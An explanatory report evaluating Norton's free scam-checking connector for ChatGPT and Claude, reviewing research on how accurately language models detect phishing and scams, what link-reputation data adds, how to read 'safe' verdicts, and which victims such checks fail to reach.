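In Bangla, Claude caught all 9 phishing emails but also flagged 52 of the 170 safe ones. Its precision, the share of flagged emails that were phishing, was 15%, compared with 67% in English.

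The test included only 9 phishing emails, too few to show much about how often the models miss phishing in any language. The false alarm figures are more reliable, but they come from translated emails rather than ones that Bangla speakers wrote. Clumsy wording is a traditional sign of phishing, so awkward translation could make an email look suspicious. Hasan and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the models' weakness in other languages, and both explanations may be partly right. Pogorelec's Croatian test used a scam message, so it doesn't show how Norton or Claude would treat a genuine Croatian fine.

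#### The wording of the question and the message

The same researchers compared different prompts on 180 safe emails and 20 phishing emails. One only asked the model to classify the email. Another listed five things to consider, including an urgent tone, suspicious links and requests for sensitive information.

With the simple prompt, Claude caught 80% of the phishing emails, and 84% of the emails it flagged were phishing. With the list, it caught every phishing email, but only 68% of the emails it flagged were phishing. GPT-4o got worse on both measures with the list. The share of phishing emails it caught fell from 100% to 87.5%, and the share of flagged emails that were phishing fell from 76% to 58%.

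Twenty phishing emails are too few to identify the best prompt, but they cast doubt on the idea that a more detailed question always gets a more accurate answer. Colburn suggests a different question, which asks the chatbot to find the red flags itself and explain them. He doesn't test it against a plain "Is this a scam?". It may well produce a more useful explanation without making the verdict any more accurate.

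Text in a message can also influence whether the model judges it to be a scam. Even ordinary polishing can help a scam go undetected, which is a concern because, as Colburn points out, scammers now use AI to remove the bad grammar that used to give them away.

Hasan and colleagues selected 189 phishing emails from those that all three models had previously caught, and had GPT-4o rewrite them in professional business English without changing what they asked for. Claude then missed 24 of them and GPT-4o missed 8. Grok-3 missed none, but it had also flagged nearly a quarter of the safe English emails in the language test, so its perfect score may be partly due to flagging too much.

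## Does checking the links make the verdict better?

A polished phishing email may have no suspicious wording, but its link usually still has to lead to a site the scammer controls. Norton presents this as the main reason to add its tool to a chatbot. In its launch article for the Claude connector, Norton argues that its threat data and ratings of web addresses offer insights that Claude or ChatGPT can't provide alone.

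The argument is plausible because a scammer can copy a courier's genuine customs text and change only the link, so nobody could tell the two messages apart without checking the address. In its article, Norton doesn't say how often this happens or how many extra scams its link data catch.

### Adding ScamAdviser's ratings to the prompt

The closest published test of the idea is a benchmark that Cem Topcuoglu of Northeastern University and seven co-authors released in July 2026. Four of the co-authors are at Gen, Norton's parent company, and one is at Ariel University in Israel. The team tested nine general language models, but not Genie, on 2,742 messages and posts from Reddit, Google Images and people paid to submit screenshots.

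The researchers labelled 1,295 of these samples "scam", 645 "clean" and 802 "uncertain". They used "uncertain" when even an expert couldn't decide without more information, such as the sender's address or details about a link.

In the simplest prompt, the researchers asked the model to choose one of the three labels. For the link test, they extracted the web addresses from each sample and expanded any shortened ones. They treated the 10,000 most popular domains as probably safe and looked up the rest on ScamAdviser, which gives websites a trust score. They turned each score into a phrase such as "Very Likely Unsafe" and added it to the prompt, with an instruction to answer "scam" if any link was unsafe.

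With the ratings, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 52.7%. (The paper calls this measure micro F1, which equals accuracy here because each sample gets exactly one label.) GPT-4o caught 88% of the scams without the ratings but only 49% with them. It gave far fewer scam warnings with the ratings, but the share that were correct (its precision) rose from 66% to 80%.

The other models show a similar trade-off. In this table, the first figure in each pair is without link ratings and the second is with them:

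| Model | Accuracy | Scams caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.0% → 51.4% | 58.5% → 65.2% | 63.9% → 61.2% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 50.7% → 49.6% | 62.8% → 45.0% | 69.3% → 75.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.2% → 54.1% | 98.5% → 78.7% | 48.3% → 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% → 50.9% | 95.8% → 62.6% | 49.9% → 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% → 61.9% | 91.9% → 67.9% | 61.4% → 75.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.4% → 50.8% | 91.7% → 60.2% | 52.2% → 64.9% |
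| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.3% → 35.9% | 82.9% → 10.5% | 66.8% → 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 61.6% → 52.7% | 87.8% → 49.3% | 65.8% → 80.1% |

With the ratings, accuracy rose for five of the eight models, but seven of the eight caught fewer scams. Llama 3.1 70B missed about four times as many scams, but its accuracy was almost unchanged because it recognised more of the clean and uncertain samples.

For someone about to pay, the worst mistake is a false "clean" label. The published rates imply that GPT-4o made this mistake on about 50 samples without the ratings and about 260 with them.

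Topcuoglu and colleagues call the results "not promising", and every model did better with at least one of their other prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose to 63% when the prompt just listed twelve common signs of a scam.

#### Why the ratings may have hurt

The paper doesn't explain the drop, so the reasons below are guesses. The prompt had instructions for unsafe links but none for safe links or messages without links. A model could easily have taken the lack of an unsafe rating as a sign that a message was safe, although many scams contain no link.

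Some ratings were probably unhelpful too. The Reddit posts date from January to April 2024, and scam sites often disappear quickly, so ScamAdviser may have had little left to assess. A scammer can also use a Google form or a WhatsApp link, whose domain is popular and genuine.

The labels may also have put link data at a disadvantage. If the researchers marked a message "uncertain" because they couldn't check its link, and ScamAdviser then rated the link unsafe, a model that answered "scam" was marked wrong for what may have been the right answer. But this can't explain why the models missed so many of the messages that the researchers had labelled as scams.

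The benchmark is a good reason to doubt that link ratings improve chatbots in general, but it's much weaker evidence about Norton's tool. The models are old, and the paper gives no link-rating result for OpenAI's o1, which had the highest accuracy with the simplest prompt. The ratings came from another company, and the researchers added them to the prompt crudely. A direct test would compare Genie's verdicts on the same messages with and without its link analysis.

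### Many scam links have no record

Checking a link's reputation works only if someone has already examined the link or its domain. Lu and Butler looked up the 31,288 links in their Reddit collection on VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 70 security engines. No engine had analysed 22,344 of them (71%). Of the other 8,944, 64% had never been flagged as malicious. At least one engine had flagged the rest, which made up about 10% of all the links.

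Analyses were even rarer for newer links, and 90% of those from 2025 had none. This is a problem for a scam checker, because people mostly ask about messages they have just received.

The figures probably overstate the gap somewhat. The researchers extracted the links from screenshots, and a single misread character produces an address that no security company has seen. Their collection also includes links to WhatsApp, Telegram and other genuine services, which engines should not flag. Even so, these errors would have to be enormous for coverage measured at 10% to actually be good.

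Google Safe Browsing, which provides the warnings in Chrome, also misses phishing sites. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, with an average delay of 4.5 days.

Norton's link data could be considerably better than this. Tom's Guide's *NordVPN's Next-Gen Antivirus scores 94% in independent phishing and malware testing* reports that Norton Antivirus Plus detected 96% of 250 live phishing links in an August 2026 test by the lab AV-Comparatives. Security products can differ widely. In AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025), Avast, another Gen brand, blocked 95% of the phishing links, while Dr.Web blocked 38%. So replacing ScamAdviser's ratings with Norton's might have changed the benchmark results a lot.

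However, these tests are of antivirus software, and they don't show whether Genie uses the same data or gets the same results. A lab also has to find phishing links before it can test them, so its tests presumably leave out some of the newest and least reported ones.

### What a checker can learn about a new site

A checker can still investigate a site that nobody has reported. If the link is shortened, the first step is to find out where it leads. Bit.ly's reputation doesn't help, because honest businesses use it too. Lu and Butler found link shorteners in every category of scam they studied, and they recommend analysing shortened links and redirects instead of relying only on antivirus scores, which may lag behind new scams. Norton's tool already follows redirects, as they recommend.

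Following a link doesn't always reveal what the victim would see. Lu and Butler note that websites often handle requests from antivirus services differently from ordinary visits. Opening the link also carries a small risk. Adnan and colleagues point out that a phishing link may contain a code unique to the recipient, so the scammer could learn from even an automated visit that the message reached someone.

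Once the checker knows the final address, it can look up the domain's registration date. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that phishing domains that scammers had registered themselves existed for a median of 16.3 days before a blocklist included them. By looking at domain age, a checker can detect a very new domain on the first day of a scam, without waiting for a blocklist.

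Domain age is less useful when a scammer breaks into someone else's website, because the scam page inherits the site's age and perhaps its good reputation. These compromised domains had a median age of 86 days. Some scammers' own domains were also quite old by the time they appeared on a blocklist, with an average age of 206 days. Honest new shops have young domains too, so a checker that treated a young domain as proof of fraud would raise many false alarms.

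### Letting the model investigate

The ScamAdviser test gave each model a short rating and no way to find out more. In *ScamFerret* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025), the model chose its own checks. It could read a site's pages, look up the site's registration and security certificate, and search the web, X and Reddit for complaints. It could take up to ten steps before giving a verdict.

The researchers compared this with a single prompt containing the site's address, the text of its front page and a list of common scam features. On English-language sites, GPT-4's accuracy was 83.3% with the single prompt and 97.2% with the tools. The share of scams it caught rose from 79.0% to 96.4%, while its false alarm rate fell from 12.5% to 2.0%. By contrast, most of the models that received ScamAdviser's ratings raised fewer false alarms but missed more scams.

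This is encouraging for Norton, whose tool uses several of the same kinds of evidence. But the choice of websites probably made the task easier. The scam sites came from public lists, so a web search could turn up the report that put a site in the test. Many of the legitimate sites came from Trustpilot, where they were likely to have reviews. A fake courier page that went online this morning would have no reports or reviews to find.

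That matters because when GPT-4 found no complaints about a scam site on review websites, it sometimes took this as a sign that the site was legitimate. Models may have made the same mistake with missing ScamAdviser ratings. Norton's "Unknown" rating is a sensible way to avoid it, provided the chatbot doesn't tell the user that Norton "found nothing wrong".

#### Text messages

A text message gives the model less context than a website does. Wang, Zhai and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty in *Can You Walk Me Through It?* and describe SmishX, a system that collects information about the domain and the brand named in the text. Adnan and colleagues later based the single-message part of their own scam detector on SmishX.

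SmishX passed its raw evidence straight to the model that made the final decision. Adnan and colleagues added a separate step that compares the links, phone numbers and email addresses in a message with the brand's real ones, then gives the model a short summary. They also improved how the system extracts those details. With the same language model, the system caught 100% of phishing texts, up from 91.3%, and recognised 98.5% of legitimate texts, up from 97.2%.

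The test included only 287 phishing texts, so catching 100% of them doesn't mean the system would never miss one. The researchers had also corrected some of the labels and added ten messages of a kind their new step handles well. But the system still caught all 259 phishing texts whose original labels they hadn't changed. Because SmishX already looked up links, the improvement suggests that how a system uses link evidence matters, as well as whether it has any.

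A genuine link could still lead the new system to a wrong verdict. Spam from well-known brands often contained genuine links and contact details, and after these passed the check, the system tended to call the whole message legitimate. Unwanted advertising does little harm, but the same reasoning would be more dangerous with a scam that includes a real bank's web address next to the scammer's phone number, although the new step checks phone numbers for that reason.

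#### Seeing the address without a rating

A chatbot without Norton can still read the web address in a message. *FraudSMSWalker* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that helps, using 699 pairs, each made up of a text message and the webpage it links to. Many of the genuine pages asked the visitor to log in or pay, as scam pages do.

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus model caught 30% of the frauds and recognised 83% of the genuine cases when it was given saved page content without the web address. When the address was included, it caught 76% of the frauds but recognised only 26% of the genuine cases, and its overall accuracy fell from 58% to 50%. The model often treated an unofficial-looking domain as a sign of fraud, although honest companies use such domains too.

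Hiding the address didn't eliminate false alarms either. In a separate test on live pages with the addresses hidden, nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each recognised at most about 30% of the genuine cases as genuine. Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose difficult examples, so these rates would understate how well the models do on ordinary messages.

The results suggest that Norton's data could help mainly by reducing false alarms, whereas the company's marketing is mostly about catching hidden threats. With only an address to go on, Qwen treated almost everything unfamiliar as suspicious. A reliable record could show that an odd-looking domain does belong to the courier's payment company. This remains a guess, because Zhou and colleagues didn't give the models any reputation data.

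#### Current models on scam websites

The newest models may need less help if they can look around the website. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and asked six recent models to explore each one and say whether it was legitimate. On average, the models identified 97% of the scams. GPT-5.6 Luna identified 96% and Claude Haiku 5.5 identified 88%, and neither labeled any of the 53 legitimate sites a scam. When the researchers hid the web addresses from three of the models, the share of scams identified fell by only 4 percentage points.

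That leaves little room for link reputation to improve the result, but the test favoured models that judge a site by its contents. The researchers made sure every scam site displayed a clear warning sign before the visitor paid or gave away information, adding the sign themselves on about half of the sites. A real phishing page can copy a bank's login page almost perfectly, with only the address wrong. And a chatbot that reads only the pasted message doesn't see the site.

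A model with access to more evidence may not use it. In another part of the study, the models had to complete tasks on the scam sites, such as buying something. The researchers explicitly allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to consult other websites, but neither did in 100 attempts. Claude has a much clearer reason to check when a person asks it whether a link is safe.

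## How accurate is Norton's tool, and what should a user make of its verdict?

Neither Norton nor an independent laboratory appears to have published a miss rate or a false alarm rate for the scam checker in ChatGPT or Claude. The public evidence about its verdicts comes from two journalists, who tested it on seven messages in total.

### Seven messages

Tom's Guide's *I thought this credit card alert was real* describes four checks in ChatGPT, made some months before the Claude test. Pogorelec tried the other three messages in Claude in November 2026.

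| Chatbot | Message | Scam or genuine? | Norton's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Text offering part-time work | Probably a scam | Unknown |
| ChatGPT | Email saying a payment had failed | Scam | Phishing, high confidence |
| ChatGPT | Email from "Mark" about easy money | Scam | Gambling scam, high confidence |
| ChatGPT | Line-up for the Lollapalooza music festival | Genuine | Legitimate, but be cautious |
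| Claude | Croatian text about a speeding fine | Scam | Extortion scam, high confidence |
| Claude | Black Friday offer for a password manager | Genuine | Safe, high confidence |
| Claude | Cloud storage renewal notice | Probably a scam | Phishing |

The last verdict comes from CyberSec24's *Norton Adds Free Scam Checks to Claude* (2026), a summary of Pogorelec's article that the site wrote with AI assistance. According to CyberSec24, the notice was vague and the available information didn't prove it was malicious. Norton classified it as phishing anyway, and advised checking the storage subscription through the provider's official app or website. The advice is sensible, but the evidence doesn't support the phishing label. If the notice had been genuine, someone who trusted the label and ignored the advice could have let their storage lapse.

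The job text is the only one of the seven that Norton couldn't classify. The Tom's Guide reviewer called that check "a dud" and later blamed the lack of information in the screenshot. Norton didn't call the text safe, and it advised caution with unsolicited job offers, but she was already suspicious and learned nothing new. ChatGPT alone might well have given a firmer warning, though she doesn't report asking it.

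The set is also less varied than it looks, because two of the five likely scams were about a problem with a cloud subscription. At least four of the seven messages were screenshots, which may not have shown the full web addresses, so the results are weak evidence about Norton's link analysis. The reviewer treated the festival email as genuine, although it had landed in her spam folder. She was probably right, but she doesn't describe confirming it with the organisers.

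In Tom's Guide's *I tried 3 AI-powered scam detectors to help keep me safe online*, another reviewer tested the version of Genie in Norton's security software on a fake FBI email, a fake PayPal email and a text about unpaid tolls. Genie caught all three. It took 29.8 seconds to check the FBI email and about half as long for the others. Bitdefender's detector also caught all three, so the scams were too easy to show which product was better.

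TechFinitive's *How does Norton Genie work?* reports that the standalone Genie recognised that an email claiming to be from the investor Warren Buffett was fake. FutureFive New Zealand, reviewing Norton 360 Advanced, found Genie's responses "fast and clear", but that doesn't show they were accurate. These reviews add tests of four scams but none of genuine messages.

### How little the seven results prove

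Norton cleared both genuine messages in the chatbot tests, so its observed false alarm rate is 0%. With only two messages, though, the true rate could be much higher. A tool with a 78% false alarm rate would clear each genuine message 22% of the time, and both about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05).

Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would have produced the observed result less than 5% of the time. By that convention, two correct verdicts rule out only false alarm rates above 78%, a limit called the one-sided 95% upper bound. Norton's true rate is probably far lower, but two emails are too few to show it.

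The limit on the miss rate depends on how the tester scores the job text, assuming that it and the cloud storage notice were both scams:

- If "Unknown" counts as a miss, Norton caught four scams out of five, and its true miss rate could be as high as 66%.
- If the tester leaves the job text out, Norton caught four out of four, and the limit is 53%.
- If "Unknown" counts as a warning, Norton caught five out of five, and the limit is 45%.

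Norton marked at least four of its seven verdicts "high confidence", and all four were right. With so few cases, such verdicts could be right 99% of the time or only about half the time.

A useful test needs far more messages. A checker would have to clear 59 genuine messages without a false alarm to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. Even these calculations are optimistic, because they assume a random sample of messages judged by one unchanging tool, whereas the journalists chose the messages themselves and used different chatbots, months apart.

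### What a "safe" verdict is worth

The chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong depends on the checker's error rates and on what share of submitted messages are scams.

Imagine a checker that catches 88.9% of scams and wrongly flags 2.4% of genuine messages. These are not Norton's rates. They are Claude Sonnet 4's results from Hasan and colleagues' small test of English emails, and they serve here only as an example. If people submit 1,000 messages and the checker rates each one either "safe" or "scam", the results look like this:

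| | Half are scams | A tenth are scams |
|---|---|---|
| Scams rated safe | 56 | 11 |
| Genuine messages rated safe | 488 | 878 |
| **Share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong** | **about 10%** | **about 1.2%** |
| Scams rated scam | 444 | 89 |
| Genuine messages rated scam | 12 | 22 |
| **Share of "scam" verdicts that are wrong** | **about 3%** | **about 20%** |

The checker performs equally well in both columns. A "safe" verdict is less reliable when half the messages are scams, because the checker has more chances to miss one. When only a tenth are scams, "safe" is usually right, but about one warning in five is a false alarm.

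Norton hasn't said what share of the messages it receives are scams. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO, 2026) points out in its guidelines for testing scam protection that people use these tools only when they are already suspicious. Scams are therefore probably more common among checked messages than in an ordinary inbox, which makes a "safe" verdict less reliable than users might assume from the checker's error rates alone.

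The user often knows things that affect how likely a message is to be a scam. Someone who ordered shoes from abroad last week has a reason to expect a customs notice. For someone who hasn't ordered anything, the same notice is much more likely to be a scam, and a "safe" verdict should be less reassuring.

Norton's third rating, "Unknown", could make "safe" more reliable. If the imaginary checker rated 30 of the 56 missed scams in the first column "Unknown" instead of "safe", and its other verdicts stayed the same, only about 5% of its "safe" verdicts would be wrong. But a checker that used "Unknown" too often would leave many people without an answer, as happened with the job text.

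#### Acting on the verdict

Even a small chance of error matters if the message asks for a lot of money. Suppose the tool rates a $3,000 invoice "safe". If 1.2% of "safe" verdicts are wrong, the expected loss from paying is $36. If 10% are wrong, it is $300. Looking up the company's number and calling to check takes a few minutes.

CyberSec24 suggests that users who get a "safe" result visit the sender's official website before accepting an offer or entering payment details, as Norton advised for the Black Friday email.

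Checking the claim separately also deals with false alarms. If Norton flags a genuine speeding fine, the recipient can find the fine on the official website and pay it there. A false alarm therefore does little harm unless the user deletes the message without checking.

Checking is harder when there is no official website to visit, as with a stranger offering a job or an investment. In such cases, a warning is a good reason to stop. A "safe" verdict means only that the checker didn't find enough wrong with what it received, and it shouldn't persuade anyone to send money.

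### Why Norton's awards don't answer the question

Norton's security software has done well in laboratory tests, including one that sounds especially relevant. In October 2025 Norton 360 Deluxe passed AV-Comparatives' *Fake-Shops Detection Certification 2025* (2025), which tests whether security software recognises fraudulent online shops.

AV-Comparatives randomly selected 500 fake shops that were still online and opened them in Chrome on a Windows 11 computer. It also opened 100 popular legitimate shopping sites. To pass, a product had to detect at least 80% of the fake shops without flagging any of the legitimate sites.

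The certificate doesn't give Norton's exact score, so Norton could have missed up to 100 of the 500 fake shops. The false alarm result is more informative because Norton judged all 100 genuine shops correctly, which puts the upper limit on its false alarm rate at about 3% by the same arithmetic as before. The two genuine messages tested in the chatbots gave a limit of 78%. But the genuine shops were popular ones, which are the easiest to recognise, and a small honest shop that opened last month would be a harder test.

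The bigger problem is that the laboratory tested a different product. Norton 360 Deluxe reads the address of every site the browser tries to open and can block the connection. The connector receives only what the chatbot sends, which may be a screenshot with no address, and it can't block anything. The two products may share some of Norton's data on websites, in which case the certificate is weak evidence that the connector's link checks are accurate. The laboratory's test didn't measure how well Genie judges the wording of a job offer.

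The same applies to AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), in which Norton and six other brands received the top award, "ADVANCED+". That test measured how well antivirus software protects against threats from the internet. A text from a fake recruiter may contain no harmful file or website for antivirus software to block.

Norton's *AI Scam Protection* says that Safe SMS, a separate feature from the connector, offers "up to 10x better scam detection". According to the footnote, Norton got this figure from internal testing that compared text-message detection with Genie to its previous version without Genie. A tenfold improvement could mean going from catching 5% of scams to 50%, or from 9% to 90%, so without the starting rate a customer can't tell how many scams the feature misses.

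The "over 90% accuracy" in the title of AWS's 2024 customer story refers to Genie, but the story is promotional material from a supplier, and Genie is an older product.

### Has anyone tested Genie itself?

At least one independent laboratory planned to test Norton's scam protection. Artifact Security's *Scam & Phishing Evaluation H1 2026* (2026) is the plan for a test of products from six companies, and it lists Norton's as "Norton 360 Advanced; Genie Scam Protection". The laboratory funded the test itself. The scenarios included deepfake impersonation, fake jobs, investment fraud, tech support scams, romance scams and fraudulent shops.

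Artifact Security planned to finish testing on 27 February and issue its final report on 16 March. AMTSO's listing for the test, *Artifact Security Scam and Phishing Evaluation H1 2026* (2026), gives a publication date of 22 July, while an earlier version gave 6 May. Neither version contains results, and there is no sign of a public report elsewhere. The plan lets companies opt out of publication, but nothing indicates that Gen did so, and the laboratory may just be late.

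The results wouldn't settle how accurate the connector is. If testing kept to the schedule, it ended before Gen announced the ChatGPT app on 4 March. The laboratory also planned to install every available layer of each company's protection, including browser extensions and email and text-message integrations. If Norton's browser extension blocked a fake shop, the laboratory could credit the whole package even if Genie would have called the shop safe.

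AV-Comparatives' *Single Product Tests and Reviews* lists two tests of scam checkers commissioned by Norton's rivals: a 2026 test of Trend Micro's ScamCheck and a 2025 test of McAfee's Scam Detector. The recent entries don't include Genie. A company that commissions a test has an interest in the result, so a commissioned test of Genie would be weaker evidence than an independent one, but still better evidence than seven messages.

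### A test that would settle it

A laboratory could test Norton's claim that its tool improves on the chatbot alone by giving the same chatbot the same messages twice, once with the connector on and once with it blocked.

The test messages should be new, because Norton might already have links from a public list of scams in its database. AMTSO suggests creating fake identities with email addresses and social media profiles, collecting everything that people send them, and submitting it to the tools. Testers can also reply to the scammers and submit each new stage of the conversation.

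The test also needs plenty of genuine messages, including ones that resemble scams. Volunteers could supply real bank alerts, customs notices and renewal reminders, with personal details removed.

Testers would need to make both checks at almost the same time, because scam sites can disappear within hours. AMTSO says testers should confirm that each site still works, and that a tool shouldn't lose marks for failing to flag a dead one. Building imitation scam sites would avoid this problem, but a new imitation has no reputation, and reputation is one of the things Norton checks.

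Each check should start in a new conversation with the same question. In the Norton half of the test, the tester should ask for Norton by name and confirm that the chatbot called the tool. Repeating each check several times would help, since ChatGPT gave Squire both good and bad answers to an identical question. The tester should also record Norton's card separately from the chatbot's comments, because a correct warning from Claude could hide a wrong verdict from Norton.

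Scam checkers often give ambiguous answers, so AMTSO recommends a detailed scoring process that testers apply equally to every tool. For this test, it would be most useful to report the shares of scams flagged, rated "Unknown" and called safe. The chatbot's answers without Norton would need the same three categories, so that "I can't tell yet" didn't count as a miss for Claude and a warning for Norton.

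Testing the same messages with and without Norton makes the comparison much more precise, because the tester can concentrate on the messages where the two results differ. In an invented example with 500 scams, the chatbot catches 440 both with and without Norton and misses 30 both times. It catches 25 of the other 30 only with Norton and 5 only without it. The miss rate is therefore 11% without Norton and 7% with it. If Norton made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5, in either direction, would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 tests.

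Norton's tool could also make a chatbot miss more scams. Most of the models in the ScamAdviser benchmark caught fewer scams when they received link ratings, and a chatbot might likewise accept a scam it would otherwise have flagged if Norton returned "safe". Testers would need to run the same comparison on the genuine messages to see whether Norton reduces false alarms.

The tester could also use the same data to check how often "high confidence" verdicts were right, counting "safe" and "scam" verdicts separately. Since the connector is free, a laboratory or university could do all of this without Norton's help.

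## Which scams does a check on request leave untouched?

Even a perfectly accurate scam checker helps only the people who use it. When Gen launched the ChatGPT version, its chief product officer, Leena Elias, said people were "already asking ChatGPT whether they should click, pay, or respond". But many victims never ask anyone whether a message is a scam, and others ask only after they have paid.

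### When people ask for help

OpenAI divides a typical scam into three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. The scammer makes contact, stirs up excitement or panic, and then takes money or information.

Norton's sample package text puts the claim, the fee and the link in one message, so a check at first contact can examine nearly all the evidence.

An investment scam takes longer. OpenAI describes one operation, probably based in Cambodia, that sent bulk texts inviting people to join WhatsApp groups. Anyone who joined saw half a dozen accounts chatting about investing, one of them posing as an expert. The scammers had written the whole conversation. Eventually the "expert" suggested that the newcomer invest too.

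The first text contains little for a checker to assess. By the time the "expert" asks for money, the target may trust the group and see no reason to check.

In *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately*, Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied 405 Reddit posts from people seeking help with scams. Among the posts about a scam still in progress, 75 came before any serious harm and 186 after some harm. Another 32 concerned someone who didn't believe they were being scammed. The researchers chose posts to cover 12 types of scam, so these proportions may not hold for victims in general. People who spot a scam early may also have less reason to post.

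A check made after the first payment can still help, because many scammers ask the same victim for more money. A correct warning could prevent a second payment, and the victim could use Norton's advice tool to find out what to do next.

Suspicion doesn't always stop people. Chanenson and colleagues found that financial insecurity led some people to go ahead without investigating. One job seeker in the study felt that a request for their details wasn't right, but the pay was good and they badly needed work.

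### Victims who trust the scammer

In *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026) used language models to label 13,082 Reddit posts about scams against older adults. Relatives had spotted the scam in 74.4% of the posts, and the older adults themselves in 14.4%. So a worried son or daughter often thinks to check when the person talking to the scammer doesn't.

The relative can paste the messages into Claude, but then has to convince the victim. In 3,979 posts that recorded how the older person reacted, 68% described them resisting warnings or staying involved with the scam. The share varied greatly by type of scam:

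| Type of scam | Posts describing resistance or continued involvement |
|---|---|
| Romance | 90.7% |
| Investment | 86.3% |
| Impersonation of an organisation or authority | 31.5% |
| Phishing or account takeover | 28.2% |

Families are more likely to ask Reddit for help when a warning has failed, so the true failure rates are probably lower. But that doesn't obviously explain the gap between romance scams and phishing. Romance scams are also among the types that chatbots struggle to recognise.

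A scam verdict may not address why a victim stays in contact with the scammer. One woman told her child that even if the relationship wasn't real, it was with someone who talked kindly to her. A post on the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba described a grandfather who accepted that earlier sellers of health products had been scammers but was sure the latest one was honest.

### Does advice change what people do?

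A victim might accept a verdict from a chatbot more readily than one from a relative. There is little evidence either way.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 participants, some of whom acted as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, and the rest decided without a discussion. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed their decisions.

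The experiment is a reason not to assume that people who like a chatbot's advice will follow it. It doesn't show that scam warnings fail, because how much to give to charity is a matter of preference, whereas someone can learn a new fact from a scam check.

*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) tested an AI system that predicts what a scammer would say next in a chat and shows the user that prediction and a scam score. If the other person then writes something very similar, the user has good reason to be suspicious. The system made people better at detecting scams, notably job scams, but those most at risk were often the least receptive to its help.

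### Phone calls and quick payments

People seem to find it harder to end a phone call than to ignore a message. In *International Students and Scams* (2025), 72.9% of participants said they had continued communicating with a phone scammer before stopping, compared with 43.8% for emails and texts.

Norton's tool can check a phone number, but scammers can fake the number that appears on the screen. To check what a caller is saying, such as a claim to be a prosecutor, the user would have to type out a description while the caller waits.

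*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a scam call with 98 people. One group received no warnings, another received a single AI warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third saw AI predictions of the caller's next words throughout the call. Participants rated their suspicion at five stages.

When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 5.23 without warnings, 6.00 with the single warning and 6.27 with the predictions. At the final stage, when the caller announced a summons, the scores were 4.43, 5.63 and 5.73.

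The researchers conclude that a single warning has only a temporary effect, because the group that got one didn't differ significantly from the group that got none. But the single-warning group's scores at the last two stages were close to those of the group that saw predictions throughout. With only about 33 people in each group, the experiment is weak evidence that continuous help works better than one well-timed warning.

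The study also measured suspicion, which doesn't always make people hang up, and the participants knew from the start that the call might be a scam. In both groups that got help, the AI's messages appeared without anyone asking for them, which Norton's connector can't do.

Some checks don't need a chatbot. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports on focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94. One participant suggested asking a caller who else in the family knew about the problem. A scammer imitating a grandson's voice might struggle to answer, and the person being called can ask without putting down the phone.

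A scam that rushes its victim can leave enough time for a check, but a frightened person may not think to run one. Genie took about 30 seconds in the slowest of the Tom's Guide checks. One Reddit poster in Wang and colleagues' study described a caller who wanted money within five to ten minutes and threatened to bombard an older relative with messages.

Once the victim has paid, even a correct verdict may not help much. Among the Reddit posts that reported whether the victim recovered any money, only 5.5% described a full or partial recovery.

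### People who don't use chatbots

In the September 2025 TrueDot survey that OpenAI published, 16% of older Americans had used AI to help spot a scam, compared with 36% of all adults. Older people were also more likely to be concerned about being targeted by a scam or falling for one (78%, compared with 68% of all adults). The margin of error would be larger for older people alone than for the full sample, but a 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

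The 16% figure is probably out of date. The News International's *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever* (2026) cites research by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, showing that generative AI use among people aged 50 and over rose from 9% in 2023 to 30% in 2025. But most people in that age group still didn't use chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* (2026).

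Nearly two-thirds of older people in the TrueDot survey said they would be likely to use a free, simple tool. Norton's connector is free, but someone who has never used a chatbot may not find it simple, because they first have to open a chatbot account, find the connector and switch it on.

Regular users won't check everything either. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) reports that 58% of US adults, and about 7 in 10 of those aged 60 and over, receive suspected scams every day. People will presumably check the messages they're unsure about, so a convincing scam may go unchecked.

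### Scams that come through the chatbot

A chatbot's own website can also host a scam. *How Criminals Abuse Claude’s Own Website to Spread Malware* (Moravec, 2026) describes fake "Download Claude" pages that Gen found on claude.ai, Anthropic's real domain. The attackers made them with ordinary Claude features for publishing conversations and other content, without breaking into Anthropic's systems, and then bought Google ads to bring in visitors.

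The pages told Mac users to copy a command into Terminal, a program that runs typed instructions. The command installed malware that steals passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware could also replace the apps for two popular wallet brands with fake versions that asked for the owner's recovery phrase, which gives access to the money. A second campaign used similar methods against Windows users.

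A checker that rated only the domain would probably rate these pages safe, because the domain is genuine and popular. It would need to inspect the page itself. Norton says its tool examines the destination site, but hasn't said whether the tool would catch a page like this. Visitors also had little reason to request a check, since the address was real and the only warning on one version was a thin banner saying the content was unverified.

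Sophos, like Gen, has reported malware campaigns that exploit the popularity of chatbots. *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware* (Markovic, 2026) covers Sophos's research into attackers who used the names of Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity to spread programs that steal information.

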